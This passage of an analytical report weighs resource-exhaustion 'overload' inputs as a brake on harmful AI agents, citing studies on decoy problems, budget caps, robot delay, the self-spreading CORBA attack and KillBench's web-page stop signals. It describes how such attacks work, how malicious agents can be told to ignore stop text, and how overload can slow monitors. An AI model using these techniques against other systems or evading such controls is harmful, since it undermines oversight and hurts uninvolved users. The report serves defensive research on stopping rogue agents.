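For example, if the agent needs 10 minutes to do harm and people need 15 to stop it, the overload has to delay the agent by more than 5 minutes. The best decoy problem in the earlier tests added about 15,000 reasoning tokens to GPT-5's answer, which takes 5 minutes at 50 tokens per second. A typical decoy added 7,000 tokens to o1's answers, or a little over 2 minutes at the same speed. If a single command can do the harm, such as deleting a database, the decoy can prevent it only if the agent reads the decoy before issuing that command.

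Many exhaustion attacks are also bad brakes because their inventors designed them to leave the result intact, so that the victim wouldn't notice. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered tools made Llama-3.3-70B write tens of thousands of useless tokens, but it still completed 96% of its tasks. A harmful agent that reacted the same way would still finish its work, though late and at great expense.

### Other users, overseers and unfinished work

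An overload can slow down people who have nothing to do with the agent. In the same experiments, the server's other users lost about half their throughput on average. Sivaroopan and colleagues warn that a single malicious query can monopolise a GPU. A large provider would barely notice one overloaded agent, but on a small server the brake could cause an outage.

Overloading an agent may also make it harder to oversee. A person or another model checking the agent's reasoning for signs of harm has thousands of extra tokens to read, and an input that slows the agent could also slow the model that monitors it.

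Even if the overload works, the agent still holds its credentials, and any script it has started keeps running. If its history outgrows the context window, the host might drop an instruction such as "don't touch the payroll files" when shortening it. An overload also leaves the agent wherever it happened to be, rather than in a fail-safe state that engineers chose in advance.

### A rented model with a spending cap

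Overload is most likely to stop an agent that pays for each token and has a budget, because it raises the cost of each harmful action and the budget may run out before the harm is complete.

Suppose an agent needs 100 calls to carry out a harmful task, each call costs 2 cents, and the agent has a budget of $5. It would finish after spending $2. If a decoy adds 7,000 output tokens to every call, at $10 per million tokens, each call costs 9 cents and the budget runs out after 55 calls. The agent stops because someone limited its budget, and the overload makes it reach that limit sooner.

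There is some evidence that overloading an agent can keep it from finishing its work. Chen and colleagues list exhausted budgets and interrupted tasks among the possible effects of resource exhaustion attacks. When they attacked honest agents that had strict budgets and no reserve for resuming work, the agents completed only 21 to 31% of their tasks. A harmful agent under the same budget would presumably often fail too.

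Whether overloading an agent stops it depends on the type of cap. Microsoft points out that a monthly cap takes effect only after the provider has added up the spending, by which time the run that overspent has finished. A quota of tokens per minute only pauses the agent. An outsider usually can't tell which kind of cap the agent has, or whether it has one. The operator who set the cap does know, but can stop the agent directly instead of overloading it.

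### Copied weights on private hardware

Someone who runs a copied model on their own computers pays no per-token fee, so extra tokens use only time and electricity. At 1.72 joules per token, from one of the earlier measurements, 15,000 tokens use about 7 watt-hours, which costs roughly a seventh of a cent at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The person running the copy can also cap the length of each answer, or start a second copy when the first gets stuck.

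The original developer has an advantage because it still has the same weights, so it can use gradients to search for inputs that make this particular model use a lot of compute. In the Chatter Attack tests on a small reasoning model, answers were about 70% longer with full access to the weights than with the black-box version. The advantage shrinks if the thief has trained the copy further, and the developer still has to get the text to the copy. Even a successful attack only causes a delay, since nobody but the thief can shut the copy down until someone finds the hardware.

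### A robot that has to react in real time

For a robot, the delay itself can cause harm. Gu and colleagues note that a robot that stalls or acts late can collide with something, drop what it is carrying or freeze mid-task.

In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) measured how delay and camera angle affect safety in a simulation of a robot arm that moves bowls onto plates. The arm's model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They ran the same 200 episodes under 20 combinations of delay and camera angle, and counted an episode as unsafe if the arm moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm or pressed on something with more than 150 newtons of force.

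| Camera | Unsafe episodes, no added delay | Unsafe episodes, 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay alone raised the share of unsafe episodes by 3.5 percentage points. If the effects of the delay and the camera problem had just added up, 25% of the episodes with both would have been unsafe, but 58.5% were. Liu and Thapa Magar argue that each problem uses up part of a safety margin, and that damage occurs only when the margin is gone. In one episode, the arm coped with either problem alone, but with both it swept across the table, knocked a bowl 19 cm and pressed on the table with 201 newtons of force.

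This weakens the case for using overload as a brake, because a robot that needs an emergency stop is probably already in an unusual situation. But the study tested only one model, in simulation, and with short delays. The signs Han and colleagues showed their models could add tens of seconds of delay. The arm's model plans only 2.5 seconds of movement at a time, so with a delay that long, the arm's next move would depend on what the robot's controller does when the plan runs out.

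When the model is slow to respond, some robots wait for it, while others continue with their old plan. The choice makes a big difference even without an attack. In one *VLALagBench* (2026) task with a moving target and a 200 ms delay, the robot arm succeeded 81.5% of the time when it kept moving, compared with 48.5% when it waited. An outsider who overloads a robot doesn't know whether it will stop or keep acting on outdated information.

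Engineers are also making robots more tolerant of delay because network connections are unreliable. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a small test in which a real robot arm had to put a toy bear into a box. With an extra second of delay, an earlier method failed in all 20 trials, while the new design succeeded in 15. An overload that added the same delay would therefore have kept the earlier method from finishing the task, but usually not the new one. A physical stop button connected to a separate controller works with either design.

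### A team of agents working in parallel

Overloading one agent in a team mostly shifts work to the others. If ten agents share a list of tasks and an overload slows three of them to a tenth of their normal speed, the team still works at 73% of its former speed, so it takes 37% longer to finish. If any single agent can do the harm alone, the overload doesn't delay the other seven.

An input that spreads from agent to agent could reach more of them. In the *CORBA* (2025) model of a self-copying attack, every agent that messages from the first one can reach becomes blocked after a finite number of steps. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of threats to agents, reports that the attack worked on AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for building teams of agents, with the agents connected in several ways.

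CORBA probably comes closest to an overload that stops a whole team of agents. But it doesn't reach agents that work separately and exchange no messages, and it can spread beyond the team. If a harmful agent writes to a supplier's agent, the supplier's agents may become blocked as well, so whoever releases such an input also needs a way to stop it.

If all the agents run on one small server, a few overloaded ones can slow the whole team, along with everyone else who uses that server.

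### Stopping agents with text

The closest measurement of a brake applied from outside the agent is KillBench, a benchmark by Lee, Kim and Park (2026) in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*. It tests whether text on a web page can make a malicious agent stop. Because the text tries to persuade the agent rather than overload it, the results don't measure how often an overload would work, but they do show how agents respond to text from a stranger who wants them to stop.

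The benchmark has 550 malicious tasks, such as collecting personal data or looking for weaknesses in a website, and 250 benign ones. The researchers put the text on the second page that each agent opened. They counted an agent as halted if it stopped as soon as it saw the text, before doing anything harmful, and left out the tasks that it had already refused. The table gives the average over 13 combinations of model and agent type, except in the last column, which comes from GPT-5.2 alone.

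| Text on the page | Malicious agents halted | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, wording found by an automatic search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Meaningless text from a gradient search | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard halted 98% of one type of agent running on Grok-4.3, but the four methods averaged only 9% on Gemma4. Anyone who deliberately runs a malicious agent can quickly add an instruction to ignore such signals. When agents had that instruction, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4% and the handwritten command's to 7.7%.

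Lee and colleagues' results for a version of Qwen with its training to refuse harmful requests removed are relevant to copied weights. The legal warning halted almost none of the agents running this model, but AutoGuard halted 39% and the handwritten command 36%. Evidently, text on a page can still halt some agents after their model's refusals have been removed.

In practice the rates would be lower, because Lee and colleagues made sure every agent saw the text. If only half the agents open the right page, a method that stops 47% of the agents that see the text would stop about 24% of all agents. They also ran each combination only once, and they measured whether the agents stopped, not whether this prevented the harm.

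The damage to honest agents is a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 agents running on GPT-5.2 visit a site, and 10 of them are malicious. AutoGuard would halt about 5 of those. The 990 honest agents would complete about 218 tasks instead of 779, so more than 100 tasks would go unfinished for each malicious agent stopped. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would reduce the damage but not eliminate it, because honest agents also make payments.

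Other defenders use text that triggers the attacking model's own safety refusals. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) discusses such a method from the security company Tracebit. According to a reader's comment there, the rate at which agents gained administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. A comment is a weak source, but the figure suggests that text can sometimes work much better than it did on average in KillBench.

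### What can be said for overload

The best argument for overload is that it needs nobody's cooperation. A website's owner can use it without knowing who runs the agent, which company provides the model or where the computers are. The owner can also prepare it in advance, and delaying the agent by a few minutes is valuable if somebody uses that time to revoke its access.

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that agents can't simply ignore, as they can a decoy. A website withholds a page until the visitor solves a series of word puzzles that require general knowledge and several steps of reasoning. The server prepares the puzzles in advance and can check an answer instantly. Solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as making them.

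The gates slowed agents down but didn't keep them out. A browser agent solved them all in 2 to 5 minutes, and an agent that connected through the Model Context Protocol got through within 17 seconds. People took 11 minutes and solved only some of them. The researchers wanted to make mass scraping expensive, and a small added expense per visit may be enough for that, but it won't stop a single persistent agent. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the British test network took 5.3 hours, and a five-minute gate would have lengthened it by less than 2%.

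The gates also show why it is hard to target an overload. A puzzle doesn't distinguish a scraper from an agent booking a train for its owner, and the puzzle used here was harder on people than on scrapers or agents.

### A brake that depends on a flaw

Overload works because models waste effort on text they should ignore. Honest users want developers to fix that, and these fixes would protect a harmful agent just as well as an honest one. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers are already hardening both models and hosts against hidden instructions. Han and colleagues recommend that robots watch the first few words of an answer for signs of overthinking and switch to a smaller model when time runs short. Filters such as SHIELD learn from each attack they miss, so an overload might get past them only once.

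The flaw hasn't disappeared yet. In the decoy tests, Claude Fable 5 used more tokens under attack than a Claude model from the year before. But an emergency plan that relies on the flaw would have to be retested with every new model, and it gives people a reason not to fix a weakness that attackers can use every day.

A developer could try to avoid this by training a secret slowdown trigger into the model, like the backdoors that attackers have built. But a developer who can do that can also train the model to stop when it receives a signed command, which would be faster and more reliable. If either trigger leaked, attackers could use it to slow or stop the model, and someone with a copy of the weights might be able to remove it with further training.

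The table compares overload with the alternatives.

| Method | Reach | Speed | Selectivity | End state | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Any agent that reads the input and reacts to it | Adds seconds or minutes, and may never stop the agent | Poor: it affects every reader, and sometimes others on the server | The agent is still running and has its credentials | Many attacks on honest agents, no direct test as a brake |
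| Hard limit | Agents whose host, account or machine the operator controls | Before the next call, if the host checks each one | One agent at a time, but it also stops long honest jobs | No new calls, but perhaps half-finished work and background programs | Tests on honest agents under attack |
| Revocation | Every service that checks the credential | Under a second, or when the credential expires | Good, if each agent has its own credential | The agent is running but locked out of those services | Single timings on a small test system, one of 303 ms |
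| Stop signal in text | Any agent that reads it and complies | At the agent's next step | Poor: benign success fell from 79% to 22% or less | The agent has ended its task, but its owner can restart it | About 47% halted at best on average, 16% if told to ignore it |

An outsider can only overload an agent or send it a stop signal, and the stop signal leads to a better end state when it works. Lee and colleagues note that providers can halt an agent reliably because they have access that outsiders lack. An outsider who can identify the model's provider should therefore report the agent to that company immediately, and use any delay from an overload to give the company more time to act.
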